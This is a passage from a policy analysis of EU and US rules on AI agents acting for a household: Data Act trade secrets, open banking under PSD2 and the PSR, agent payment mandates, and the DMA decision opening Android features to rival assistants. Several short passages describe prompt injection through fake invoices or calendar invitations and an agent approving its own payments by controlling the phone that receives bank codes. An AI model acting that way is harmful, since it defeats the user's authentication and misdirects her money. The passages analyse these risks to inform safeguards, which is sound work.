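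A new ground for refusing to disclose trade secrets would matter more to agent providers. A manufacturer could refuse if it showed a high risk that the secrets would be unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed by companies subject to countries with weaker legal protection than the EU or poor enforcement. This would include European subsidiaries of foreign companies. Google is already excluded as a gatekeeper, and OpenAI and Anthropic could face this objection as American companies. The objection would be hard to sustain, since the United States has well-developed trade-secret law and the Council's draft rejects blanket refusals for a whole country. But the draft also lets manufacturers consider foreign disclosure obligations that conflict with EU law, which a reluctant manufacturer could use to support a refusal.

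Member states disagree about how strongly to protect trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria want stronger protection. Some governments also want to end the automatic notice to the authority when a manufacturer refuses to share data. Without that notice, a pattern of unjustified refusals would be harder to spot.

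Two parliamentary committees disagree with the Commission, according to *Regulating Data* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The legal affairs committee's draft would delete the new ground for refusal. The consumer protection committee's draft would prohibit refusals based on "generalised assumptions" about a country or type of recipient, and have authorities review each refusal quickly. The consumer committee's version seems best for the household, since a manufacturer could still protect a real secret and a provider would not lose the whole month to an unfounded objection. However, the joint draft from the two committees leading the negotiations does not address the point, and Simmons & Simmons take this as a sign that they accept the Commission's wording.

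The omnibus would also relax the switching rules for cloud contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 if they cover custom-made services or are with smaller providers. Few contracts for today's agents are that old, so an agent developer is more likely to notice another change, which would expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term cloud contract early.

None of these provisions is in force, so manufacturers can refuse only on the existing grounds, and Article 36 still applies. Germany and seven other member states had the package taken off the Council's agenda in June, and the governments' October position may have changed the provisions again.

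### The first year

There is little sign so far that many people are using the new rights. In a survey presented in Germany in 2026, 68% of participants reported no requests for data, 29% reported some and 3% reported many. Negotiations over payment look difficult, since data holders had asked for compensation in 54% of cases and recipients had accepted it without discussion in only 12%. The survey covered businesses in general, so its results may not apply well to households with smart heating, but a small agent provider would probably face similar disputes over payment.

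Some manufacturers, such as the lock maker Assa Abloy, publish notices for individual products that describe the data each product generates and how to get it (Assa Abloy's *EU Data Act*). An agent could read such a notice before deciding what to request.

The consumer organisation BEUC blamed the law itself from the start. *From smart TVs to ebikes* (The Star, 2025) reported that its managing director, Agustín Reyna, called the act a "missed opportunity" with too many exceptions. But the exceptions probably do not explain the low numbers, because a manufacturer can invoke them only after someone has made a request. People may not know about the right, or may have had no use for a file of thermostat readings. AI agents could make such files more useful. Enforcement was also slow. Germany, home to several large heating manufacturers, had no implementing law until 30 May 2026, more than eight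 months after the act began to apply.

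## Reading bank accounts and making payments

EU payment law allows more than the Data Act, which gives the woman's agent only read access. Since 2018, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment account and start payments from it, if the customer agrees. Banks cannot demand a contract first, so in practice they have been unable to charge for this access.

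The bank is therefore the first place on the woman's list where the law helps her agent act as well as read. This access is limited, because she has to approve almost every payment herself.

### Connecting an agent to a bank account

PSD2 separately licenses account information providers, which read accounts, and payment initiation providers, which send payment orders to the bank. In France, companies apply to the banking supervisor, the ACPR. A company that only reads accounts must register and carry insurance. One that initiates payments also needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 in capital. The supervisor has three months to decide on a complete application, so a developer may not get approval in time for a particular errand.

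Most agent developers would instead work with a company that already has a licence. The EU is about to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR). The final compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) confirms that an account information provider can pass data to a third party that uses the data to serve the customer. An agent's developer could be that third party. The text is stricter about payments. A payment initiation provider must keep the customer's login details from anyone else and may not change the amount or the payee.

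The woman then tells the licensed provider which accounts it may use and why. Under the PSR, her bank must not check her consent, make the provider register with it separately, or require more security steps from her than when she uses the bank directly. Amazon, by contrast, vets each company itself before it releases a customer's order history. In open banking, a public supervisor vets each provider once for all banks. This is much faster for an agent that needs several accounts, although a bank may discover only afterwards that a provider has exceeded its permission. The bank can then deny access if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report the case to the authorities.

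The next step is strong customer authentication. The bank asks for proof from at least two of three categories: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). Typically, the provider sends the woman to her bank's app, where she approves the connection, and the bank then gives the provider access to the account through an API.

The agent can now see her balance and transactions. Under the current technical standards, the provider can fetch them up to four times a day when she is not using the service, or more often if the bank agrees. The provider has good reason to fetch her older transactions in the first session, because afterwards it can normally get only the last 90 days without a new authentication. A home insurance premium that she pays once a year may not fall within that period.

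To pay a new energy supplier, the agent prepares an order and a payment initiation provider sends it to the bank. The bank asks the woman to authenticate again, with a code tied to the amount and payee, so the code stops working if either changes. Banks in the euro area also compare the payee's name with the account number and warn her of a mismatch. Both checks help against a fake invoice that manipulates her agent, because she can see where the money is going. They help less if she approves without reading, or if the fraudster's company has a plausible name and an account in that name.

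| Step | The agent or its licensed provider | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Obtains one, or works with a company that has one | Nothing |
| Consent | Asks for specific accounts and states a purpose | Agrees |
| First access | Sends her to the bank | Authenticates |
| Later reading | Fetches new data | Nothing |
| Renewal | Asks her to renew | Authenticates again after 180 days |
| Payment | Fills in the amount and payee | Authenticates, with some exceptions |

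Under the PSR, the bank would normally authenticate her only for the provider's first access. The provider would handle renewals and could use its own method. Banks would also have to let payment initiation providers place and revoke standing orders. This should help with the woman's other task, stopping an old standing order, though the text does not specify whether a provider can revoke one that she set up herself.

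### Standing authority to pay

An agent is less useful if it has to interrupt its user for every payment. The current standards let banks skip strong authentication for some payments, including repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, payments to someone on the user's list of trusted payees, and online payments of up to €30. The bank decides whether to use these exceptions, and it must ask for authentication again once a series of small payments reaches a set total or number. The exceptions were not designed to let an agent choose how to spend a budget.

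The PSR adds an exception that comes closer. After one authentication, a bank could make recurring transfers of varying amounts whenever the payee asks for them, if the customer and the payee have agreed on the frequency, the amounts and the circumstances in which they can vary. The woman's energy supplier could then collect a higher bill in winter without asking her each time. Her agent could prepare this arrangement, but because it covers only one payee, the agent could not use it to switch her to a cheaper supplier in March.

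The text also mentions variable recurring payments, in which a licensed provider makes payments of different sizes under one permission. It treats these as a "premium" service that banks can offer by contract and charge for, so an agent developer would have to negotiate for them.

The UK is further ahead. It kept PSD2's basic structure after leaving the EU, and since 2022 its largest banks have had to support variable recurring payments between a customer's own accounts. The customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment and each period. The provider can then move money within those limits without asking again. Banks and payment companies have been extending the system to household bills under commercial agreements. The UK has also stopped requiring customers to log in to their bank repeatedly to keep sharing account information. Instead, they reconfirm their consent with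 the provider every 90 days.

This is the closest open banking comes to giving an agent standing authority. The agent could, for example, decide each evening how much to move into savings. Because the customer normally fixes the destination in advance, a malfunctioning agent could move too much money or move it at a bad time, but could not easily send it to a stranger. Fixing the destination may be safer than asking the customer to approve every payment, since people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

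Neither system gives an agent general authority to choose both the payee and the amount. Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* says that strong authentication rules were "designed for human-initiated payments" and expects new rules on consent and liability. Freshfields (2026) says that payment companies have to decide whether to accept payments from an agent at all, how to verify that the agent is legitimate, and how to ensure that a payment matches the payer's instructions.

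### When the new EU rules will apply

The PSR comes with a third Payment Services Directive, PSD3, which mainly covers the licensing and supervision of payment companies. The Commission proposed both in June 2023, and the final round of political negotiations took place on 26 November 2025 (Council of the EU, *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the result in May 2026, voting 50 to 2 for the PSR (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

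Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the member states adopted their formal positions on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) says that the committee backed the rules again on 1 December and that Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December.

The PSR is close to adoption but not yet law. Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest. The exception for recurring transfers would apply immediately, probably in early 2027. Until then, the woman's agent has to work within PSD2.

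PSD2 and the PSR cover only payment accounts. A separate proposal, the Financial Data Access regulation (FIDA), would extend customers' rights to savings, mortgages, investments, pensions and many kinds of insurance. The woman's agent could then get her policy data through an interface instead of waiting for her insurer to answer under the GDPR. FIDA would give read access only, so the agent still could not change the policy.

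FIDA has moved more slowly than the payment package. The Commission proposed both on the same day in June 2023, but the Parliament and the Council began negotiating FIDA only in 2025 and did not reach a deal that year. They were also considering whether to exclude gatekeepers, as the Data Act does. The original proposal allowed two years between entry into force and general application, so an agent cannot rely on FIDA for an errand in December 2026, however the negotiations end.

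### Shared passwords and screen scraping

Before banks offered APIs, budgeting apps relied on screen scraping. The customer gave the app her banking password, and the app logged in as her and copied the figures from the page. Screen scraping spread because it did not require the bank's cooperation.

Sharing a login also made it hard to limit an app's access. An app that only needed to add up spending received a login that might also let it move money. The bank could not reliably tell the app from a thief. The customer often had to change her password to cut the app off, and a redesigned web page could break the connection. With an API, the app's provider identifies itself to the bank, the bank can limit the provider to reading account data, and the customer can withdraw one provider's access without affecting the others.

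PSD2 restricted screen scraping by requiring providers to identify themselves, but it sometimes let them use the web page the customer uses when an API failed. Under the PSR, licensed providers would have to use the bank's dedicated interface, with narrow exceptions. The PSR's preamble says that access without proper identification "should, in any circumstances, never be performed".

An AI agent that operates a bank's website with the customer's password is doing a form of screen scraping, but it can also decide what to click. A developer that runs such an agent on its own servers may be providing a payment service, which requires a licence. The legal position is less clear for software that runs on the customer's own computer under their control. The customer would still be taking a financial risk, because the law requires them to take reasonable steps to protect their login. If money disappeared,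 the bank could argue that they had been grossly negligent and refuse a refund.

Strong authentication limits the danger only if the agent cannot complete it. If the agent controls the phone that receives the bank's code, it can approve its own payments. The bank would then record a successful authentication even though no human checked the payment.

For these reasons, banking is the clearest case in which lawmakers should replace screen automation rather than tolerate it. But replacing it works only if the official interface is good enough to use. The PSR requires that interface to perform at least as well as the bank's own customer interface, and presumes it is unavailable if five consecutive requests get an error or no answer within 30 seconds.

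### The American dispute over access and fees

Open banking in the United States grew out of private contracts and screen scraping. Data aggregators such as Plaid connect apps to thousands of banks. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finalise a rule implementing it until October 2024.

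The American rule required banks to share data free of charge, through a developer interface, with third parties the customer had authorised. Each authorisation would last up to a year before the customer had to renew it. Banks would have had to share the account details needed to set up a payment, but not to accept payment orders from an agent, so even at full strength the rule mostly covered read access.

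Banking groups sued as soon as the CFPB issued the rule. Under new leadership, the bureau stopped defending it and in August 2025 asked for comments on a rewrite. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it. That left agent developers dependent on whatever terms the banks would offer.

One question in the rewrite is who may request a customer's data. The statute defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone authorised to act for another person, and Congress was not thinking of software. Banks argue that the phrase covers people with a close legal duty to the customer, such as a trustee, and not any company whose terms she has accepted online. Fintech companies, which offer financial services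 through software, reply that the customer's authorisation is enough. A right that she could exercise only by herself would be of little use to her, because few people can do much with raw bank data.

The CFPB asked whether a representative should owe the customer fiduciary duties, meaning a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first. Many AI companies would struggle to accept such a duty, particularly if they earn money by recommending products. It could still be good for customers, because an agent that chooses someone's energy supplier ought to act in that person's interest.

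The other main question is price. In July 2025, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told aggregators that it would start charging them for customer data. Forbes reported that Plaid alone would have to pay about $300 million a year, more than 75% of its 2024 revenue.

JPMorgan defended its fees by saying that other companies were profiting from a secure system it had paid for. It also pointed to the volume of requests. According to an internal memo reported by CNBC, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, of which only 13% came from a customer initiating a transaction. Plaid answered that background requests are normal once a customer has authorised a connection, and that apps need them to warn people about overdrafts or suspicious activity. Fintech companies also accused the bank of using fees to weaken competitors, and argued that customers should not have to pay, even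 indirectly, to use their own data.

Frequent data requests cost banks money, but a bank that competes with budgeting and payment apps has a reason to charge more than its costs. The 2024 rule banned fees, while the PSR keeps basic access free and lets banks charge for additional services. The European approach seems more durable because it gives banks some reason to build interfaces that do more than the law requires.

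The reported figures allow a rough estimate of what agents' requests could cost. According to the memo, about 1.08 billion of the June requests came from a single aggregator, which CNBC identified as Plaid. At $300 million a year for that monthly volume, each request would have cost a little over two cents. Assuming one request per check, an agent that checked one account four times a day would cost nearly $3 a month, and one that checked every hour would cost about $17. A developer with paying subscribers could absorb the smaller amount. A free app with millions of users might have to check less often, charge its users or stop supporting the bank.

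The final prices are probably lower than JPMorgan first proposed. The bank and Plaid signed a new agreement in September 2025 that included fees, but they did not publish them. By November, JPMorgan had agreements with the companies behind more than 95% of aggregators' requests, and CNBC reported that it had accepted less than it originally sought. Large aggregators can negotiate fees, but a small agent developer has to accept the price an aggregator passes on. Fees could also push some developers back to screen scraping, which would leave customers less protected.

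### Fraud

The best official European figures on payment fraud come from joint reports by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank, which compare types of payment. In their 2024 report, fraud made up about 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023, against 0.001% for credit transfers. The EBA's *Payment services and electronic money* page lists a 2025 edition that also covers the effect of strong authentication.

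Open-banking payments are usually credit transfers, but these headline figures do not separate them from transfers that customers make directly. Credit transfers also include very large payments between businesses, which lower the rate by value. The figures therefore do not show that an open-banking payment is 30 times safer than a card payment.

The same 2024 report found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required. International payments are riskier for other reasons too, so authentication does not explain the whole difference. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to remove the check just because it slows agents down.

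American data point to a possible fraud problem with third-party connections. JPMorgan said in its memo that bank transfers initiated through aggregators were 69% more likely to lead to fraud claims than other transfers on the same network. The bank was arguing for fees at the time, and a relative increase means little without the underlying rate. The United States also has no general equivalent of Europe's authentication rules for bank transfers. The figure is a reason for regulators to publish separate fraud rates for payments through third parties, which would do more to resolve the question than either side's estimates.

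Authentication works best against a thief who does not have the customer's phone, and much less well when a fraudster persuades her to approve the payment. The Portugal Brief reports that the PSR would require banks, subject to conditions, to refund victims within 15 business days when a fraudster has posed as their bank. Victims of a fraudster posing as an energy supplier would generally not be covered. Under the PSR, a payment that a third party starts or modifies without the customer's consent is unauthorised, but it is unclear how this would apply if a prompt injection changed the payee and the customer then approved the payment on her phone. Her bank would have a strong argument that she had consented.

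### Mandates for agent payments

Card networks and technology companies have been building their own payment systems for agents. Most of these do not need access to the customer's bank account, because the agent pays with a restricted version of the customer's card.

Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict to a particular agent and a particular use. The agent never needs the real number, and the network can cancel the token without cancelling the card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also lets an agent sign its requests to an online shop, so the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a similar token, limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time.

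Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, focuses on recording what the user allowed. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital statements, so anyone can check who signed them and whether they have been changed since. If the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the user signs a Cart Mandate with the exact items and price. For a later purchase, the user signs an Intent Mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The card network and the bank then receive a Payment Mandate, which states that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

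Records like these could resolve many disputes. If an agent spends €60 under a mandate for €40, the mistake is easy to prove. The law firm Osborne Clarke uses the term "bounded delegation" for authority limited by explicit rules and evidence, and warns that without it, agent payments will be difficult to defend in disputes. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that some platforms that allow agent purchases have already changed how they handle fraud and chargebacks, in which a customer has a card payment reversed.

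The Intent Mandate fits EU law poorly. Strong authentication for an online payment has to link it to a specific amount and payee, and an instruction to buy water filters for less than €40 specifies neither. Card rules exempt payments that the seller initiates without the customer's involvement, such as a monthly subscription, but an agent that picks a shop and places an order is acting for the buyer. Developers can avoid the problem by asking the buyer to approve the final basket, as ChatGPT Wallet does for its American users. To let an agent buy without that approval, they would need the bank to apply an exemption, or regulators to accept an advance mandate with a spending limit.

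A mandate protects the seller and the bank as well as the customer. If the woman signs a mandate for filters up to €200 and the agent orders too many but stays within that limit, her signature is evidence that she authorised the purchase.

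## Opening phones and large platforms under the Digital Markets Act

The woman approves her payments on a phone that also holds her calendar, messages and the apps of most companies she buys from. If her agent could use the phone as she does, it would not need a separate connection to each of those companies.

Article 6(9) of the DMA lets a user's agent read data that gatekeepers hold about the user, and Article 6(7) gives other companies' software access to features of the phone's operating system. Neither article binds the user's insurer or supermarket, although an agent that can operate the phone may be able to operate their apps too.

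### Continuous data from gatekeepers

Article 6(9) applies only to the services that the European Commission named when it designated each gatekeeper. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Google's as Search, Play, Maps, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Shopping and online advertising. Gmail is not listed because the Commission accepted in 2023 that it was not an important enough gateway between businesses and consumers. The article therefore does not cover the mailbox with the woman's bills and contracts.

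Article 6(9) is a large improvement on the GDPR for the services it covers. Amazon's portability API, for example, can supply new orders often enough for an agent to notice that a price has risen or a subscription has renewed.

The main difficulty is the work for developers. Each gatekeeper runs its own review and structures its data differently, so a developer that wants data from Amazon, Google and Meta has to go through three reviews and build three connections.

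There is little public evidence on how many people use these tools or how often transfers fail. The study by Wang and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it used downloaded files and did not test the APIs. Article 6(9) can supply an agent with recent data, but it is still unclear whether it does so reliably for ordinary users.

### The duty to open operating systems

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its own services use. The rule covers only features that a designated operating system or virtual assistant controls or gives access to.

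This is a relative standard. If Gemini, Google's assistant, can open a taxi app and order a ride, Google has to let rival assistants do the same, but rivals have no claim to capabilities that no Google service has. Gatekeepers may still protect the integrity of the system with "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures that they can justify.

Google has had to comply since March 2024, but the article does not list the Android features that an AI assistant needs. The Commission therefore opened a specification procedure in January 2026 to spell out what Google must do. It published draft measures on 27 April in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* and adopted the final measures on 16 July.

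The decision is binding, but it contains no finding that Google broke the law, and the Commission cannot impose fines in this kind of procedure. If Google fails to carry out the measures, the Commission can open a separate case, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide turnover.

The reasons for the decision mostly concern competition. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and Google has reserved many of the features that make an assistant useful almost entirely for Gemini. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued before the decision that rivals need access equivalent to the gatekeeper's own, and that ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

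### The 11 features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the decision, divides the features into four groups.

| Group | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | No |
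| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that different apps have stored on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unprompted, based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
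| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating the user | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change phone settings | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use the AI models built into Android | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

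Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, counts 12 features, probably because it lists integration with Google's own apps separately. The Commission includes that integration under structured on-device integration.

Suppose the woman is cooking and tells her agent to cancel a streaming service she never watches and order a cheaper detergent. Hotword detection lets the agent hear her. Centralised access lets it look for the subscription in data her apps have stored on the phone, if she and those apps allow it. Google's services already do this through an Android system called AppSearch.

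The agent could cancel the subscription through structured integration, in which an app's developer publishes tasks the app can perform and an assistant triggers one of them. Google has to make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available in this way. The agent could then find the contract and send the cancellation through Gmail, even though Article 6(9) does not cover it.

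If the supermarket's app doesn't offer ordering as a task, the agent can use screen automation to open the app in a separate virtual window, read its contents and tap the buttons while the woman keeps using the phone. Android already has a tool for this, Computer Control, which Google reserves for its own services.

The Commission describes structured integration as depending on the choices of both the app developer and the user, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. A shop that declines to offer "place an order" as a task might therefore still receive orders from an agent that taps through its app.

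The resource features could also protect her privacy by letting an agent sort her bank statements and bills with a model on the phone, without sending them to a server. The measures do not require on-device processing, so a provider can still upload everything if she consents.

Google must offer interoperability free of charge on all Android devices, including those made by other companies. When it adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services.

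### How certification will work

For five of the features, Google may give access only to assistants that meet conditions on privacy, security and integrity. It cannot add commercial conditions, such as requiring a share of the assistant's revenue.

According to Wolters Kluwer, an assistant can be required to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on what the user wants, and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection. Its developer may have to show that it keeps up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and has procedures for testing the assistant against them.

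Google still has to turn these phrases into tests. Bologa suggests testing how the assistant handles a malicious calendar invitation, an attempted transfer of data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has since withdrawn. Tests like these are better than general promises because a certifier can repeat them and compare the results.

The reasoning requirement is harder to defend on security grounds. A simple agent that only reads bills and drafts cancellations may be safer than a very capable one, yet it could fail the requirement. The Commission provides a separate process for services that do not use AI, but it is unclear whether a simple AI agent would qualify.

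A developer can apply to Google or to an independent certifier Google has approved, and whichever receives the application must answer within four weeks. Google can revoke a certificate, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures do not define how strong this evidence must be, and that Google's automated detection of harmful apps has a record of false alarms.

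Two other rules limit Google's control. Its own services must meet the same conditions, and users can opt out of certification for a particular service on their own phones. A user who trusts an uncertified assistant can therefore let it use the restricted features.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
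| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, in Android 19 |

A developer that applies on 1 May should have an answer by the end of the month, two months before the August deadline. If the application is refused, the developer would have to change the assistant or appeal, which could take up the remaining time.

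### Google's objections

Google made its fullest case against the decision in August. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both lead Android security at Google, object to open access to sensors, the user's opt-out, the independent certifiers and what they see as a conflict with EU cybersecurity law. Twelve outside experts signed the post.

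The signatures deserve some weight, but several of the experts work for testing and certification companies, which could gain business from a stricter scheme. Two experts quoted near the start of the post were reacting to the April draft, which did not yet include certification. The fraud statistics in the post cover scams in general and do not measure how much fraud assistants with system access would add.

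The strongest objection concerns sensors. Any app, whatever its purpose, may ask for a continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen. Google cannot require a certificate first, though it can require one for system integration, which includes dimming the display. Kleidermacher and Liderman overstate the case when they call this access "hidden", since the measures require the same user consent and awareness as Google's own services. But the woman can consent without knowing whether an unfamiliar company can keep recordings of her kitchen secure.

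According to Bologa, Google asked to restrict these features too. The Commission refused because rivals would get only the access Google's own services have, though it left room for Google to ask again. This reasoning makes sense as a competition argument, but it assumes that equal access carries equal risk whoever receives it. Requiring certification for ambient data would be worth a four-week delay.

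Google's security executives call loopholes such as the opt-out "a gift to scammers". A caller posing as someone from the woman's bank could talk her through switching off the protection, and a malicious app could then operate her phone. Without an opt-out, however, Google and the certifiers it approves would decide which assistants she can use fully on a phone she owns. The opt-out should stay, with protections such as a plain warning and a delay before the change takes effect. The measures leave room for these because they forbid cumbersome settings only when they are unnecessary.

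As Wolters Kluwer describes the measures, Google approves the independent certifiers and can suspend assistants or revoke their certificates. This is hard to reconcile with the warning in Google's post that independent certification could give apps access "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". Google cannot veto individual applications to an independent certifier, and it should not be able to, because many applicants will be its competitors.

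The conflict with cybersecurity law is more difficult. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to design digital products with few ways in for attackers, while the Android decision creates new ways for outside software to reach the system. The Commission replies that the act still applies, which settles the law in principle but doesn't explain how engineers can satisfy both duties.

In April, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise of open access at the level of ordinary apps and certification under the Cyber Resilience Act for deep access to the system. The final decision also has an open tier and a restricted one, but Google writes the conditions for the restricted tier. An outside standard would leave Google less discretion, though no suitable one seems to be ready. Kleidermacher and Liderman point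 out that even the European AI security standard released in December 2025 does not address the particular risks of agents.

In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google also argues that assistants already have safe access to Android because phone makers vet them. This may be true of assistants that a manufacturer builds into its phones, but it does not help a user who wants to install a different one.

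Google said on 29 September that it had appealed. The case is before the EU's General Court (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the company was appealing decisions that would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

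Bethell's warning of "irreversible harm" to privacy concerns a separate decision, issued the same day as the Android one, which requires Google to share anonymised search data with rivals from January 2027. The appeal does not automatically suspend either decision, so Google has to keep preparing for the deadlines unless the court orders otherwise. Cases at the General Court often take two years or more, so the Android features could be open before it rules.

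### Apple's position

Apple (2026) sent the Commission a long response to the April draft, although the draft applied only to Android. Apple has an interest in the outcome because Article 6(7) also binds it. It wrote that applying the same measures to the iPhone would be "fundamentally incompatible" with its approach to product design.

Apple argued that consent screens are a weak safeguard because people cannot meaningfully manage permanent permissions for many apps that interact with one another. It also complained that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a company it knew was breaking the law. Certification and suspension address much of this concern for the five restricted features. A good part of it still applies to ambient data and Android's built-in AI models, where Google can take integrity measures if it can justify them but cannot vet companies in advance.

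Apple's complaint about free-riding is a weaker objection to the decision. Apple says competitors would pay nothing for technology that cost billions of dollars to develop. But the DMA itself requires interoperability to be free, so this is an argument for changing the law.

As an alternative, Apple proposes a trusted agent inside the operating system. The woman's chosen assistant would ask the system's agent to find her gas contract and send a cancellation. The system's agent would check that the request matched what she wanted, then carry it out without giving the assistant direct access to her data and apps. A prompt injection that took over the assistant would then have less access to exploit.

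The drawback is that every rival would depend on an AI system Apple controls. Apple would decide which requests were legitimate, and a poor system agent would limit what a better rival assistant could do. The design would be fair only if Apple's own assistant had to go through the same agent under the same limits.

Apple has kept some features out of the EU. It released its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the United States in October 2024 but did not bring them to iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the DMA. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary critical of the Android decision, says that Apple has withheld or delayed new features in the EU but has not, as far as its author recalls, removed existing ones. In July it said that an AI assistant built into the iPhone's system was unlikely to reach the EU soon. No equivalent of the Android decision covers AI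 on the iPhone, so iPhone owners cannot count on the same access by August 2027.

Daring Fireball expects new Android features to reach Europe late as well, because Google will have to prepare them for rivals before it can launch them there. It also considers whether Google might withdraw the deeply integrated version of Gemini from the EU, though it doubts the decision allows this. Article 6(7) guarantees rivals only the access that Google gives itself, so removing features from Gemini could weaken their claims.

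The commentary mainly predicts that Google will build all the required interfaces and no major assistant will use them. It cites Apple, which had to let other companies' browser engines onto European iPhones, where none has appeared. This example is a useful warning about rules that apply in only one region. The comparison is imperfect, though, because most people do not notice which engine a browser uses, whereas carrying out tasks in other apps is a large part of what AI companies are trying to sell.

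The Commission allows Google to apply checks and oversight to rival assistants for the five restricted features, so Daring Fireball is wrong to say that Google may apply none.

### Who controls the gate

According to Bologa, George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, argues that incumbents gain commercially from portraying openness as dangerous. This is plainly true of Google, which has its own assistant, and of Apple, which would face similar duties. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show which ones are false. Google's concern about sensors is well founded when checked against the measures, but its concern about oversight of certifiers is not.

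Wolters Kluwer has the opposite worry, that the Commission gave too much control back to Google. The five restricted features let an assistant find out what is happening on the phone and act on it, so they are the ones a competitor needs most. Google is now allowed to consider a developer's reputability when deciding on access. In a 2025 decision about connecting devices such as headphones to iPhones, however, the Commission held that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefited from Article 6(7), and that trust was too subjective a reason for excluding them.

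The most likely explanation, according to the same analysis, is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. If so, it has a good case, because an agent could send emails from the woman's account or buy things in her name, which a faulty pair of headphones cannot do.

Other changes since April also favour Google. The draft required it to submit public versions of all its progress reports, but the final measures automatically require one only for the final report on each feature. The Commission also replaced some duties to provide a particular API with duties to achieve a result. This gives Google's engineers more freedom but makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. A developer can test a documented API directly, whereas showing that a rival gets the same results as Gemini takes a careful comparison.

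Google cannot leave an application unanswered for months, charge for access or exempt Gemini, and users can bypass the certificate. But Google could still write conditions that Gemini already meets and that others would find expensive to meet. The draft terms due in February are the best opportunity to prevent this, because the Commission and rival developers can comment on them. The appeals process is a clearer flaw, because a developer that Google rejects must appeal to a body that Google appointed. The Commission should insist on an independent body.

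### The woman's phone now and in August 2027

Today, an assistant that the woman installs on her Android phone, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs in a sandbox that keeps it separate from other apps. She can open it, talk to it, show it a photo of a bill and grant it ordinary permissions, such as access to her calendar. Several steps of the errand require more access than this.

| Task | An assistant she installs today | The same assistant in August 2027 |
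|---|---|---|
| Respond to its own wake word with the screen off | No, Google reserves this | Yes |
| Search for contracts across her apps | Only through separate connections | Yes, for data that apps store on the phone and agree to share |
| Send a cancellation from Gmail | Only through a separate connection to her account | Yes, through the phone |
| Order detergent in the supermarket's app | No, Google reserves screen automation | Yes, on the phone's side |
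| Approve a bank payment | No, she does it | No, she should still do it |

If Google requires a certificate, the assistant needs one to use any of the new abilities except the wake word, unless the woman opts out. Google has to deliver the features in Android 18, which her phone may never receive if it is a few years old.

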